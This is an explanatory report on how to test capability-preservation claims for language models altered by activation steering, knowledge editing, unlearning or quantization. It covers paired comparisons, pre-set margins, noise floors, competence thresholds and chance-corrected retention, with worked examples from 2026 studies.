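# How to test whether an edited language model has kept its capabilities

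## What a capability-preservation claim says

Training a large language model is expensive, so developers who want to change one thing about a finished model usually edit it instead of training a new one. They might want to make its answers more cheerful, correct a fact, remove information about attacking computer networks, or make the model run on cheaper hardware. Whoever publishes the edited model often also claims that its other abilities have survived, which is called a capability-preservation claim.

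Capability-preservation claims are usually imprecise. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), for instance, concludes that steering preserves a model's general capabilities, based on changes "typically below 5%" on two benchmarks. Testing such a claim requires first deciding which abilities it covers and how large a loss it allows.

In this report, an edited model is a model changed after training by activation steering, knowledge editing, unlearning or compression. The unedited model, or baseline, is the same model without the change, run under the same conditions. In steering, it is usually called the "unsteered" model. Most of the available evidence comes from open models (those whose weights anyone can download) with about 10 billion weights or fewer, and much of it comes from compression studies.

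### Four kinds of edit

Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the numbers that pass between layers while the model runs. These numbers, the activations, form a long vector at each position in the text. To build a steering vector, a developer records the activations for pairs of contrasting examples, say a cheerful and a gloomy answer to the same question, and averages the differences. During generation the developer's code adds that vector at a chosen layer, multiplied by a strength:

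x′ = x + αv

Here x is the original activation, v the steering vector and α the strength; a negative α steers the opposite way. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, uses this form, and Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write the same step as a term mv added to a layer's usual output. The vector is added whatever the prompt is about, so one meant to change the mood of an answer can also disturb the arithmetic in it. Xu and colleagues found that stronger steering moved outputs toward the target and made coherent, on-task answers less likely. The size of the loss varies a good deal with the method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method of steering a Llama model with 70 billion weights toward honesty lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, by 16 points, while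 another kept it within about 3 points of the baseline.

Knowledge editing changes a fact stored in a model. After an election in Mexico, for example, a developer can adjust a small set of weights so that the model names Claudia Sheinbaum as the country's president. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) uses this example and lists the usual checks: the model gives the new answer, gives it again when the question is rephrased, and answers unrelated questions as before. The last property is called locality. But the weights behind one fact also help compute others. *MedKIT* (2026), a study of adding medical knowledge to models, found that methods that rewrite the weights directly also affected related facts and lowered general capability. The usual checks can miss this damage even when it is nearly complete. In *Sequential knowledge editing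 breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits, either one after another or in batches. Three of the five pairings of model and editing method fell to between 21% and 28% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. In all three, every edit succeeded and locality looked normal.

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model, such as personal data that a user wants deleted, copyrighted text or material useful to an attacker. The crudest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the target texts so that the model gets worse at predicting them. Unlearning tends to remove related knowledge too. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) applied gradient ascent to Wikipedia passages in an 8-billion-weight Llama model and then asked it multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the target passages, 3.6 points on other passages from the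 same domain and 2.9 points on passages from distant domains. An earlier paper, *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024), reports that using a method called RMU to remove economics and law also lowered scores on econometrics and jurisprudence.

Compression makes a model smaller or cheaper to run, most often through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit code has only 16 possible values, so quantizing to 4 bits rounds nearly every weight. This isn't meant to change any particular ability, so nobody can list in advance which abilities are most at risk. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, tested several models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. Going from 16 bits to 4 lowered a Qwen model's score from 91.1% to 87.7% and a similarly sized Mistral model's score from 54.5% to 36.5%.

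### Items, suites and the paired table

An item is a test question and a rule for scoring the answer. A suite is a set of items meant to measure one capability, such as GSM8K for arithmetic reasoning. The control set contains the items that check for damage to anything the edit was not meant to change, so it depends on the edit. *ICCU* (2026), a study of unlearning, uses questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as the target and MMLU, which has roughly 14,000 questions on 57 subjects, as the control set. If a developer wanted to correct a model's chemistry instead, some of the same MMLU questions would be the target.

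The chance level is the score a model could get without the capability, either by guessing or by always giving the most common answer, whichever scores higher. Guessing scores 25% on four-option questions such as MMLU's, the figure given in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026). In a yes-or-no suite where 70% of the right answers are "yes", the chance level is 70%. The margin is the largest loss, in percentage points, that the tester will accept, and the tester sets it before the test. A fall from 60% to 57% is a loss of 3 percentage points, or 5% of the original score.

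In a paired comparison, both models answer the same items, and the tester records whether each model got each item right. The results fill a two-by-two table. The numbers below extend an example from *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) to 1,000 items, and the letters follow *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026).

| | Edited model right | Edited model wrong | Total |
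|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model right | d = 600 | b = 150 | 750 |
| Unedited model wrong | c = 150 | a = 100 | 250 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | N = 1,000 |

The table's row and column totals give the two scores, 75% each. The loss in score is (b − c)/N, the share of items lost minus the share gained, which is zero here. The discordance, or churn, is (b + c)/N, the share of items that only one model gets right, which is 30% here. Kübler and colleagues call this the flip probability. "Discordance" is the safer name because two models can also give different wrong answers to an item, which the table counts in cell a along with the items on which they agree.

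Two versions of a model can have similar accuracy but get different items right. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compressed one Qwen model to 4 bits by two methods and compared the results on 1,000 GSM8K items, averaging over five repetitions. The scores differed by 0.58 points, but 9.12% of the items were right only in one version and 8.54% were right only in the other. At 8 bits, far fewer items can change. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compares three small models with their 8-bit versions on 307,900 decisions and finds accuracy changes of at most 0.018 points, with between 948 and 1,240 items changing correctness in each direction.

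A tester who keeps only the two totals cannot recover b and c. Rababah and colleagues show that if two models each score 60%, the share of items both get right could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The tester also needs b and c to calculate the uncertainty of the difference, because two scores on the same items are not independent. Kübler and colleagues calculate that, with scores near 50% and discordance near 10%, treating them as independent overstates that uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. Discordance alone does not prove that an ability was lost, but it determines how precisely a given number of items can measure the loss.

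### The claim in full

With these terms the claim can take a form that a test could confirm or refute:

*On each named suite, the unedited model was competent, and the edited model's score is lower than the unedited model's by no more than the stated margin.*

A capability-preservation claim should name its test suites because evidence from one does not carry over to another. Anand made 1,000 edits to a Qwen model with a cautiously tuned method and found its MMLU score unchanged at 62.75%. But the edited model was much worse at selecting which of several retrieved documents to rely on, and its accuracy on a deliberately difficult retrieval test fell from 59.2% to 47.1%. The claim should also cover each suite separately, because a gain on one can offset a loss on another in an average. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares steered and unsteered models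 on the same prompts and reports the changes in language understanding, knowledge and mathematics separately.

A model cannot lose an ability it never had, so a suite counts only if the baseline reaches a minimum score, the competence threshold. The margin applies to the model's true loss, which a finite set of items can only estimate. Raj's procedure accounts for this by computing, for each of three benchmarks, a lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy, which is a pessimistic estimate that allows for sampling error. It accepts a steering strength only if all three bounds stay above −1, −3 or −5 points, depending on the chosen budget.

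"No significant drop on benchmarks" is a weaker claim. A conventional significance test measures how surprising the observed difference would be if the two models were equally good. On a small suite, hardly any difference is surprising, so a model that has lost 5 points will often pass. The phrase also omits the margin, so a reader cannot tell how large a loss the test could have ruled out. Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none had declared a numerical margin in advance.

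### Four verdicts

Bhandari and Wade provide a precedent for reporting results against a margin. Before collecting data, they fixed a margin of 3 points and three labels (Equivalent, Meaningfully Worse and Inconclusive), which they assigned by the position of a 90% confidence interval. They applied these labels to the extra capability loss that steering causes in a compressed model. A general scheme needs another label for suites on which the baseline was too weak to begin with. The examples here all assume a 3-point margin.

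A suite is *preserved* when the data show that the loss is within the margin. For example, a steered model scores 0.8 points lower, with an interval from a gain of 0.6 to a loss of 2.2. A suite is *degraded* when the data show that the loss exceeds the margin, as when the Mistral model lost 18 points on GSM8K at 4 bits.

The verdict is *undetermined* when there are too few data to decide. For example, in *SemanticFold* (2026), which tests a way of shortening the sequences a model processes, accuracy at one setting was 5.33 points lower, with an interval from a loss of 15.33 points to a gain of 4.33.

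A suite is *uninformative* when the unedited model does too poorly on it for the test to detect a loss. Suppose someone compressed the worst of Anand's edited Qwen models, which scored 27.5% on MMLU, and the score didn't change. We could conclude nothing about compression, because the model had almost no knowledge left to lose on that suite. Weaker versions of this problem occur in practice. Bhandari and Wade found that steering seemed to lower the 4-bit Mistral model's score by 8 points less than the 16-bit model's, and they attribute this partly to the 18 points the 4-bit model had already lost through compression.

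Much of the confusion in published claims comes from treating an undetermined result as evidence that a capability was preserved. A test that finds no significant drop may be too small to detect one. To show preservation, the data must rule out losses larger than the margin at the chosen confidence level. In Raj's GSM8K results, accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points across 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction, yet the confidence interval included zero in 42 of them. Each of those 42, reported alone, could have been described as "no significant drop". The test had 64 items, so a 3-point loss amounted to just under two questions.

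A small observed loss does not by itself show that a capability was preserved. For a Llama model, Bhandari and Wade estimated that 8-bit compression increased the loss from steering by 1.2 points. That was well under their margin, but the interval reached 6.3 points, so the result was labelled Inconclusive. Conversely, a drop can be highly statistically significant and still acceptable. Kübler and colleagues detected a fall of 0.79 points over several datasets in a compressed Llama model, with a p-value of about 0.00002. Working back from that p-value gives an upper limit on the pooled loss of a little over one point. The result would count as preservation if the margin declared beforehand for the pooled items was 3 points, but not if it was half a point.

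### Who relies on these claims

The margin determines how strongly a developer can steer a model, if at all. In Raj's study, a margin of 1 point left 32 of the 56 combinations with a strength of zero, because no other setting was both useful and shown to be safe on the three protected benchmarks. With a margin of 3 points, only one combination ended at zero. Of the 24 nonzero strengths chosen under the 1-point margin, only 9 met the same capability requirement again when tested on new items.

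People who release compressed models rely on the claim when they ask others to accept the smaller model as a substitute. Singh notes that releases often include phrases such as "negligible degradation", based on a difference of a fraction of a point. A user who picks the 4-bit file to save memory trusts that the difference will be just as small on their own tasks, and the Mistral result on GSM8K shows that this trust can be badly misplaced.

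Anyone certifying an unlearned model needs to show that it has lost the target knowledge and kept everything else within the margin. The control set therefore has to include material close to the target. An examiner who removed law from a model and checked only distant subjects could miss a loss in jurisprudence like the one RMU caused.

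## Choosing the suites and making the two runs comparable

A tester should choose suites that cover what the edit could plausibly damage, starting with tasks close to its target. If a developer has corrected the name of Mexico's president, for example, the tester should ask about other Mexican politicians and other heads of state. If a model has unlearned how to attack computer networks, the tester should ask ordinary questions about running them. The suites should also include unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic and general knowledge, because an edit can disturb those too. Compression has no target, so the tester has to cover the tasks that users will give the model.

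It is hard to predict which unrelated tasks an edit will leave unaffected. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models toward about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and used another model to score the answers on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect, depending on the model. Steering a small Gemma model to take more initiative changed 36 other behaviours. The similarity between two behaviours' steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, so it is unsafe to make the common assumption that dissimilar vectors won't interfere. Side effects also often depend on which behaviour is steered, which a symmetric similarity score can't capture. Steering the Gemma model toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering it toward disclosing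 uncertainty made it less thorough. These scores describe behaviours such as concision, so the percentages don't carry over to arithmetic or coding, but they are a good reason to test a task instead of inferring from the vectors that it should be unaffected.

A side effect also appears only if the prompts can elicit it. A model that has become worse at calming angry customers, for example, can still do well on coding problems. Ong and colleagues therefore used six sets of prompts, including coding problems, questions about a document, messages from angry customers and borderline harmful requests.

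The test should include a separate suite of long free-form answers, such as essays, worked solutions or conversations. A multiple-choice question often requires the model to produce only one letter. In a long answer, the code adds the steering vector again at every token (a word or piece of a word), and an early mistake can affect everything after it. Multiple-choice questions would also miss most changes in how elaborate or terse the model's answers are. In Ong and colleagues' study, a single pattern that ran mostly from elaborate answers to terse ones accounted for about 64% of the variance in side effects.

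Safety behaviour also needs separate suites, since a model can keep its scores on knowledge and arithmetic and still become easier to misuse. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, Goyal and Daumé studied steering meant to stop models refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. They tested general abilities, a closely related behaviour (refusing requests that really are harmful), and robustness, meaning whether that related behaviour survives on prompts unlike those used to build the steering vector. General abilities mostly survived, as did refusals of plainly harmful requests. Robustness got worse with all five steering methods in all four models, even though the researchers had built the vectors to keep those refusals. Of the 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks they reviewed, two included a test of related behaviour and none tested its robustness.

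Ordinary capabilities can be tested for robustness in the same way, with items unlike those used to build the edit or train the model. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, compressed a 421-million-weight model that reads a text and picks one of several options. Rounding its weights to 4 bits changed 4.3% of its answers on items like its training data and 21.4% on 800 questions from public benchmarks. Much of that difference arose because the model was uncertain about the public questions. It scored only 37% on them before compression, and of the 171 answers that changed, 52 went from right to wrong and 48 from wrong to right. Unfamiliar items are therefore useful mainly when the unedited model can answer them correctly.

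Even if the tester chooses the suites well, the results support a claim about only those suites, so a phrase such as "preserves general capabilities" is too broad.

### Checking that a suite exercises the edit

Some edits are active only part of the time. If such an edit never switches on during a suite, the edited and unedited models are effectively the same, so their scores will match however harmful the edit is.

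The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a security team at Ant Group, contains a clear example. The team wanted to reduce dangerous errors in AntAngelMed, a medical model with 100 billion weights. A small classifier reads the model's activations as it writes and estimates whether a medical error is present or about to appear. When the estimates cross set thresholds, the system starts adjusting the scores that determine the next token, using a copy of the model that the team trained to make medical errors:

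new score = (1 + α) × original model's score − α × error-prone copy's score

Suppose α = 2 and two candidate words both score 5 in the original model, but 6 and 4 in the error-prone copy. Their new scores are 3 and 7, so the word the copy preferred becomes much less likely. This method changes the output scores, not the activations, so it isn't activation steering in the sense used here, but any edit that can be switched on and off raises the same problem.

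The team compared the unedited model with the conditional intervention and an always-on version. The table gives the scores and, in brackets, the share of items on which the conditional version switched on. For CFBench, it gives only the first of three scores.

| Suite | Unedited | Always on | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 66.67 | 60.00 | 66.67 (0%) |
| HealthBench (health conversations) | 88.80 | 88.41 | 90.10 (4.69%) |
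| CFBench (following constraints) | 84.31 | 81.73 | 84.31 (0%) |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 52.06 | 46.19 | 52.06 (0%) |
| AlignBench (general questions in Chinese) | 8.435 | 8.465 | 8.435 (0%) |
| WritingBench (writing) | 8.351 | 8.138 | 8.351 (0%) |

On five of the six suites, the conditional version never switched on, and its scores are identical to the unedited model's. This is good evidence that the classifier is selective, which matters to anyone who uses the whole system for mathematics or writing, but it is not evidence that the intervention is harmless when active. The always-on version scored below the unedited model on every suite except AlignBench. (The team writes that it scored below the conditional version on all six, but their table shows it slightly higher on AlignBench.) The size of the always-on version's AIME loss is uncertain because 6.67 points is only four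 problems out of 60. Sixty problems are also too few to rule out a true activation rate of nearly 5% for the conditional version, even though it never switched on.

The conditional version acted only on HealthBench, and on only 4.69% of its items. If the other answers stayed the same, those items must have gained about 28 points on average to produce the 1.30-point rise. A gain that large is possible, but variation between runs or in the grading could also explain the rise, and the averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

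The team solved this in its medical test by scoring the activated items separately. Of the answers that were safe without the intervention, 1.84% became unsafe or uncertain with it. Among the cases where the intervention switched on, the figure was 6.78%. Anyone testing a conditional edit should report the activation rate for each suite and find enough activated items to measure a loss. Forcing the edit on for every item is a useful extra test, though it may overstate the damage users would see.

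Compression and rewritten weights are always active, as is a vector added at every token. The tester should still confirm that the edit has its intended effect at the strength being tested, because a steering vector too weak to change its target behaviour will also preserve every capability. Ong and colleagues counted a vector's side effects only if it significantly changed the behaviour it targeted, and between 47 and 52 of the 67 vectors did.

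### Tuning first, then testing once

The developer should choose the layer, the strength and any thresholds on one set of items, write them down, and only then run the test on items not used to make those choices. The SingProbe team, for example, chose its thresholds on a development set, froze them before the final tests and did not change them for individual benchmarks.

Compression also has settings to freeze. Many quantization methods run sample text through the model to decide how to round the weights, and the choice of sample can greatly affect the result. Singh compressed a 3-billion-weight Llama model to 4 bits using two methods and five different samples, and with one method, MMLU accuracy varied by 6.4 points across the samples. A developer who made five versions and kept the one with the best test score would overestimate its quality. The test should use the exact file that the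 developer plans to release, and the sample text should not include test items. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, took their sample text only from the training portion of each task. They also wrote down five predictions before analysing any compression results, and reported the two that failed.

If the edit fails the test, the developer has to report the failure, not just lower the strength and retest on the same items. Suppose a developer tries ten settings, each with a true loss equal to the margin, and the test wrongly passes such a setting 5% of the time. If the ten results were independent, at least one would pass about 40% of the time. Results on the same items are correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. This kind of selection may partly explain why most of the nonzero strengths that Raj chose under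 a 1-point margin failed on new items. The developer can retune after a failure, but the next test needs new held-out items.

### What has to match between the two runs

A difference in score measures the edit only if the rest of the evaluation is the same. These have to match:

- the items
- the prompt template, including any worked examples
- the decoding settings, such as how randomly the model picks each token and how long an answer it may write
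- the numerical precision of the calculations
- the rule for scoring answers

Public results for the same task sometimes come from different items. Singh collected 2,055 public comparisons of a compressed model with its baseline on a task. In 36 of them, the two runs had no items in common, which readers could not tell from the scores alone. To prevent this, Singh computes a hash of each full prompt (a short code that changes if the text does), keeps only the items whose hashes match, and discards the comparison if fewer than 99% of them do.

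Comparing the full prompts also catches changes in the template, including unintended ones. In the evaluation software that Singh used, turning on the chat format moved each worked example from the user's message into a separate turn of the conversation, although nobody had selected that option.

Precision can change answers too. Running Khan and Tiwari's model mostly in a 16-bit format instead of a 32-bit one changed 18 of its 800 answers to the public benchmark questions. When the edit is a change of precision, the tester should keep everything else fixed. Blagojevich and Sunderland point out that people often run the compressed model on one serving engine (the program that loads the model and answers requests) and the original on another, then attribute the whole difference to compression, so they compared each compressed version with the original on the same engine.

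The scoring rule can change a model's score more than the edit does. A GSM8K solution ends in a number, which the scoring program has to find. Singh scored the same 1,000 answers from an unedited 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with two extraction filters from the same software. Accuracy was 23.2% with the strict filter and 56.6% with the flexible one. The strict filter rejected 617 answers, and another scoring program marked 336 of those as correct. The strict filter didn't allow for the dollar sign that the model had put before the number.

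Using the strict filter for both models wouldn't prevent this error. If an edit stopped the model from writing dollar signs, its score could rise by more than 30 points with no improvement in its arithmetic. An edit that made the model start writing them could appear to destroy an ability that was intact. The tester should count the answers the filter rejects for each model and read some of them.

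In a small follow-up, Singh varied the evaluation settings on the same unedited model and counted the items that changed between right and wrong. Across the five conditions tested, the count ranged from 0.84 to 1.59 times the average change from compressing the model. The study used one model, 400 MMLU items and 200 GSM8K items, so the ratios may not hold elsewhere. For that model, though, mismatched settings could have hidden the effect of compression or been mistaken for it.

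### Measuring the noise floor

Even with matching settings, two runs of the same model can give different answers. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can vary with the batch size, which is how many prompts the engine processes together, and with the low-level routines the engine uses. If two answers are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model gives. The amount of change between runs of the unedited model is the noise floor, and a tester cannot attribute a change to the edit unless it is larger than that.

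Khan and Tiwari give a simple procedure for measuring the noise floor, the number of answers that change between runs of the same model. They ran their uncompressed model in batches of 16 to get reference answers. They then repeated that run unchanged, with batches of 1, 4 and 64, and with the items in reverse order. None of the 2,294 answers changed, whereas rounding the weights to 8 bits changed 34 and rounding them to 4 bits changed 253. They describe their noise floor as a lower bound because every run used the same machine, engine and routines. Their model also answers in a single step and writes no text, so small differences have little chance to build up.

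Blagojevich and Sunderland varied more of the conditions and found more noise. They tested two models that choose from fixed options, with 9 and 27 billion weights, on 2,400 questions. The table shows how many answers changed, with a range where a result covers two engines or two compression formats. llama.cpp and vLLM are widely used engines.

| What changed between the runs | 9B model | 27B model |
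|---|---|---|
| Restarting llama.cpp, 16-bit model | 0 | 0 |
| Restarting vLLM, 16-bit model | 0 | 4 |
| Restarting vLLM, 8-bit model | 5 | 0 |
| Restarting vLLM, 4-bit model | 20 | 22 |
| Engine, 16-bit model | 6–8 | 13–16 |
| Batch size, 16-bit model | 8 | 15 |
| Routine for one type of layer, 16-bit model | 10 | 14 |
| Compression from 16 to 8 bits, same engine | 21–51 | 25–39 |
| Compression from 16 to 4 bits, same engine | 139 | 84–136 |

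Compression to 4 bits clearly changed more answers than any source of noise, but at 8 bits the result was sometimes unclear. One 8-bit version of the smaller model gave 21 answers that differed from the original's, while restarting the 4-bit version changed 20. The noise also differs between versions of a model, so the tester should repeat the edited model's run as well as the unedited model's, preferably more than once. When the researchers started the larger 4-bit model a third time, the number of changed answers ranged from 4 to 22 depending on which two runs they compared.

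These counts are flips, many of which cancel out in the score, so they give only an upper limit on the score's noise. If all 22 changes in the noisiest case had been from right to wrong, the score would have fallen by 0.92 points. That is tolerable with a 3-point margin but would use up almost all of a 1-point margin. To measure the score's noise directly, the tester can fill in the paired table from the previous section with two runs of the unedited model.

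The noise floor is probably higher for long answers, because one different token can change everything the model writes after it. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite earlier work in which the batch size and the number and type of processors changed accuracy by up to 9%. Sampling tokens at random adds more variation, so a tester who does this should run each model several times and average the scores for each item.

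## Checking that the unedited model is competent on each suite

If the unedited model is only guessing on a suite, its score is already at chance and an edit cannot lower it. This floor effect makes weak models look robust unless the tester first checks the baseline score against a competence threshold.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, made up to 10,000 edits to each of four models with AlphaEdit, a knowledge-editing method designed to leave other stored facts unchanged. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending for a passage, two older models (GPT-J and GPT2-XL) scored poorly throughout and barely changed, while Llama3-8B started much higher and gradually fell to about their level. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones, Llama3-8B held steady for about 5,000 edits and then dropped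 to the level of the other three. The researchers suggest that this kind of ability may be less sensitive to editing than factual knowledge, though they also note that the stable models mostly started with low scores. The floor effect explains the pattern at least as well, since the one model whose scores had much room to fall did fall.

A model can also seem to suffer less damage because it knew less when the test measures probabilities instead of right and wrong answers. Schessl (2026), in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, removed facts one after another from three small models. Before any edit, a Qwen model gave the right answer to a question about the Eiffel Tower a probability of about 91% per token, while TinyLlama gave it about 0.2%. After Schessl removed that fact, the Qwen model also got clearly worse at questions about the Louvre and the Brandenburg Gate, but TinyLlama got worse only at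 the one about the Louvre. Schessl's explanation is that TinyLlama barely held the facts before the edits. The experiment covered only six facts.

### How far above chance the baseline has to be

An edit that completely destroys an ability lowers the score from the unedited model's baseline to the chance level. If that drop, called the headroom, is no larger than the margin the test allows, the edit will pass.

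Suresh and Hariharan's results include a similar case. On questions that the edits were not supposed to affect, a Phi-3 model scored 3.23% before editing and 0.01% after 2,000 edits. The questions were open-ended, so the chance level was close to zero and the model had lost nearly all of its above-chance accuracy. Under a 5-point margin, one of the budgets in Raj's steering study, this drop would count as preservation.

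Even when the headroom is larger than the margin, part of the ability can disappear unnoticed:

share of the above-chance score that can vanish = margin ÷ headroom

The table shows this share for a four-option suite and a 3-point margin.

| Baseline score | Headroom | Share that can vanish |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 3 points | 100% |
| 35% | 10 points | 30% |
| 40% | 15 points | 20% |
| 55% | 30 points | 10% |
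| 75% | 50 points | 6% |

The tester can use the same formula to set the competence threshold, by first deciding the largest share s of the above-chance score that the edit may remove without failing the test:

competence threshold = chance level + margin ÷ s

If s is 10% and the margin is 3 points, the baseline needs to be 30 points above chance, or 55% on four-option questions. At a minimum, the baseline has to exceed chance by more than the margin, but a suite that barely meets this condition can detect only a near-total loss. A baseline that exceeds chance by several times the margin is much better.

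The baseline score is an estimate, so the tester should compare its lower confidence bound with the threshold. With 1,000 items, a baseline of 35% has a 95% lower bound of about 32%, which is above the minimum of 28%. With 100 items, the bound is about 26%, so the unedited model's true score may be too low for the test to detect even a complete loss of the capability.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, express headroom as a share of questions instead of points. They studied models that developers had trained further, not edited models in the sense used here, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options. The share of questions it knows is then:

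share known = (k × score − 1) ÷ (k − 1)

The maximum possible forgetting is the share of questions that the unedited model answers correctly without guessing. On a four-option suite, that share is only about 13% for a model scoring 35%, and about 67% for one scoring 75%.

A margin in points allows more forgetting than it appears to, because a model can still guess some of the answers it has forgotten. By the formula, a 3-point loss means that the model has forgotten 4% of the answers on a four-option suite and 6% on a two-option suite. To allow the same amount of forgetting on both, a tester needs a smaller margin for the two-option suite.

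### Applying the threshold to the right model

*Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (Malik, Devan and Mehra, 2026) shows both why competence checks are necessary and how they can go wrong. The researchers compressed a Qwen model with 752 million weights by converting it into a ternary model called Cloe, in which each linear-layer weight is −1, 0 or +1, multiplied by a scale. They trained the model on 72.4 million tokens during the conversion so that it could adapt to the new weights.

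For most of their tests, they used continuation scoring, in which the program calculates how probable the model finds the text of each option and takes the most probable one as its answer. They reported retention, which is Cloe's score divided by the original model's. Some of the results make no sense as measures of preserved ability:

| Suite | Original | Cloe | Always the commonest answer | Reported retention |
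|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 65.7% | 65.7% | 65.7% | 100% |
| WSC (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 36.5% | 36.5% | 63.5% | 100% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 27.0% | 27.3% | 31.7% | 101% |
| CB (does one statement follow from another?) | 8.9% | 48.2% | 50.0% | 540% |

(The study labels the fourth column "bar" and describes it as a baseline ternary model, but the numbers fit the score for always giving the commonest answer.)

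On CoLA, Cloe gave every sentence the same label. The original model's identical score suggests that it did the same, in which case neither model showed any knowledge of grammar. On WSC, 36.5% is exactly what a model gets by always choosing the less common of the two labels. Retention was exactly 100% on seven suites, and on each of them always giving the same answer would produce the score that both models got. Retention was 540% on CB because the original model did worse than guessing, even though Cloe's score was no better than a constant answer would get.

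Malik and colleagues noticed the constant labels and added two requirements. They counted a suite only if raw accuracy and balanced accuracy were each at least two standard errors above their chance levels. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each label. A model that labels every sentence "grammatical" is right on all the grammatical sentences and wrong on all the others, so its balanced accuracy is 50% regardless of the proportion of grammatical sentences.

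These guards are sensible, but Malik and colleagues applied them to Cloe, the edited model. Used this way, they remove a suite from the average when the damage is worst. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the original model scored 38.5% and Cloe scored 27.1%, slightly below the 27.8% it would have got by always choosing the most common answer. Cloe had lost essentially all of the measurable ability, so it failed the guards. The headline result, that Cloe retained an average of 77.1% of the original's performance on ten suites, therefore leaves out ARC-Challenge. If Cloe had scored 36%, the suite would have counted.

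The guards show what Cloe can still do, and the researchers list the excluded suites in a separate table and warn that 77.1% describes a selected subset. But a test of preservation has to start from what the original model could do. Judging by the percentages, most suites probably had about 300 items. If so, the lower bound of the original model's score is more than 3 points above chance on 11 of the 27 suites with reported accuracies. These are the ten in the headline average and ARC-Challenge.

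### Correcting retention for chance

Simple retention is misleading even when the baseline is competent, because a model with no ability at all keeps its chance score. On a two-option suite where the baseline is 69%, a model that only guesses still "retains" 72%. Chance-corrected retention removes this free credit:

(edited score − chance level) ÷ (baseline score − chance level)

It is 100% if the score is unchanged and 0% if the edited model has fallen to chance. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar correction to compare tests with different numbers of options, rescaling each result so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect result becomes 1. Dividing the edited model's rescaled score by the unedited model's gives the formula above.

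The table applies it to four of Cloe's suites. RACE tests reading, PIQA tests knowledge of everyday physical tasks, and SST-2 tests whether the model can classify film reviews as positive or negative.

| Suite | Original | Cloe | Reported retention | Corrected for guessing | Corrected for commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 38.3% | 34.0% | 89% | 68% | 58% |
| PIQA | 69.0% | 60.7% | 88% | 56% | 55% |
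| SST-2 | 88.0% | 59.3% | 67% | 24% | 21% |
| ARC-Challenge | 38.5% | 27.1% | 70% | 16% | −7% |

The last column uses the higher chance level, which may be slightly too strict for RACE, PIQA and ARC-Challenge. The most common answer on those suites is the position where the correct option appears most often, and continuation scoring doesn't show the model any positions. Cloe lost far more than the reported figures suggest under either chance level. With the stricter correction, the average over the ten headline suites falls from 77.1% to about 49%, and adding ARC-Challenge lowers it to about 44%.

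The correction can't replace the competence threshold. On MMLU, both models scored below what they would get by always choosing the most common answer, so the formula divides one negative number by another and gives 94%. The correction is also imprecise when the headroom is small. With 300 items, the original model's RACE score is uncertain by more than 5 points in each direction, which is over half of its headroom, so the 58% is a rough estimate.

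For these reasons, anyone who reports retention should also report the two scores and the chance level. A reader who sees 8.9% and 48.2% next to CB's retention of 540% will know to ignore the 540%. Singh set a similar rule for the compression audit. Its registered plan forbids reporting the main noise ratio without both of the numbers used to calculate it.

### Competence depends on the scoring method

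A model can be competent on a suite under one scoring method and close to guessing under another. Malik and colleagues first scored MMLU by answer letter, so the model had to choose A, B, C or D. The original model scored 44.72% this way and 27.0% with continuation scoring.

The two results probably come from different sets of questions, because the letter test used all 14,042 and the continuation scores are consistent with a set of about 300. The score on a random sample of that size would usually be within 6 points of the full score, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 18 points. The scoring method probably explains most of the gap, unless the smaller set came from unusually hard subjects.

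The choice of method reverses the conclusion about Cloe. Cloe lost more than 20 points under letter scoring, falling to 22.97%, or 24.31% after some further training, but lost nothing under continuation scoring. The researchers abandoned letter scoring because Cloe answered "A" to 98.6% of the questions, so it might have kept the knowledge and lost only the ability to answer by letter. They checked this by training a simple classifier to predict the right answer from each model's activations. The classifier was right 43.76% of the time for the original and 26.19% for Cloe, so Cloe does seem to have lost most of the knowledge. The letter test had detected a real loss that the continuation test had too little headroom to show.

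Letter scoring was also imperfect for the original model, which answered "D" to 59% of the questions. But the model still scored well above chance, which is what the test requires.

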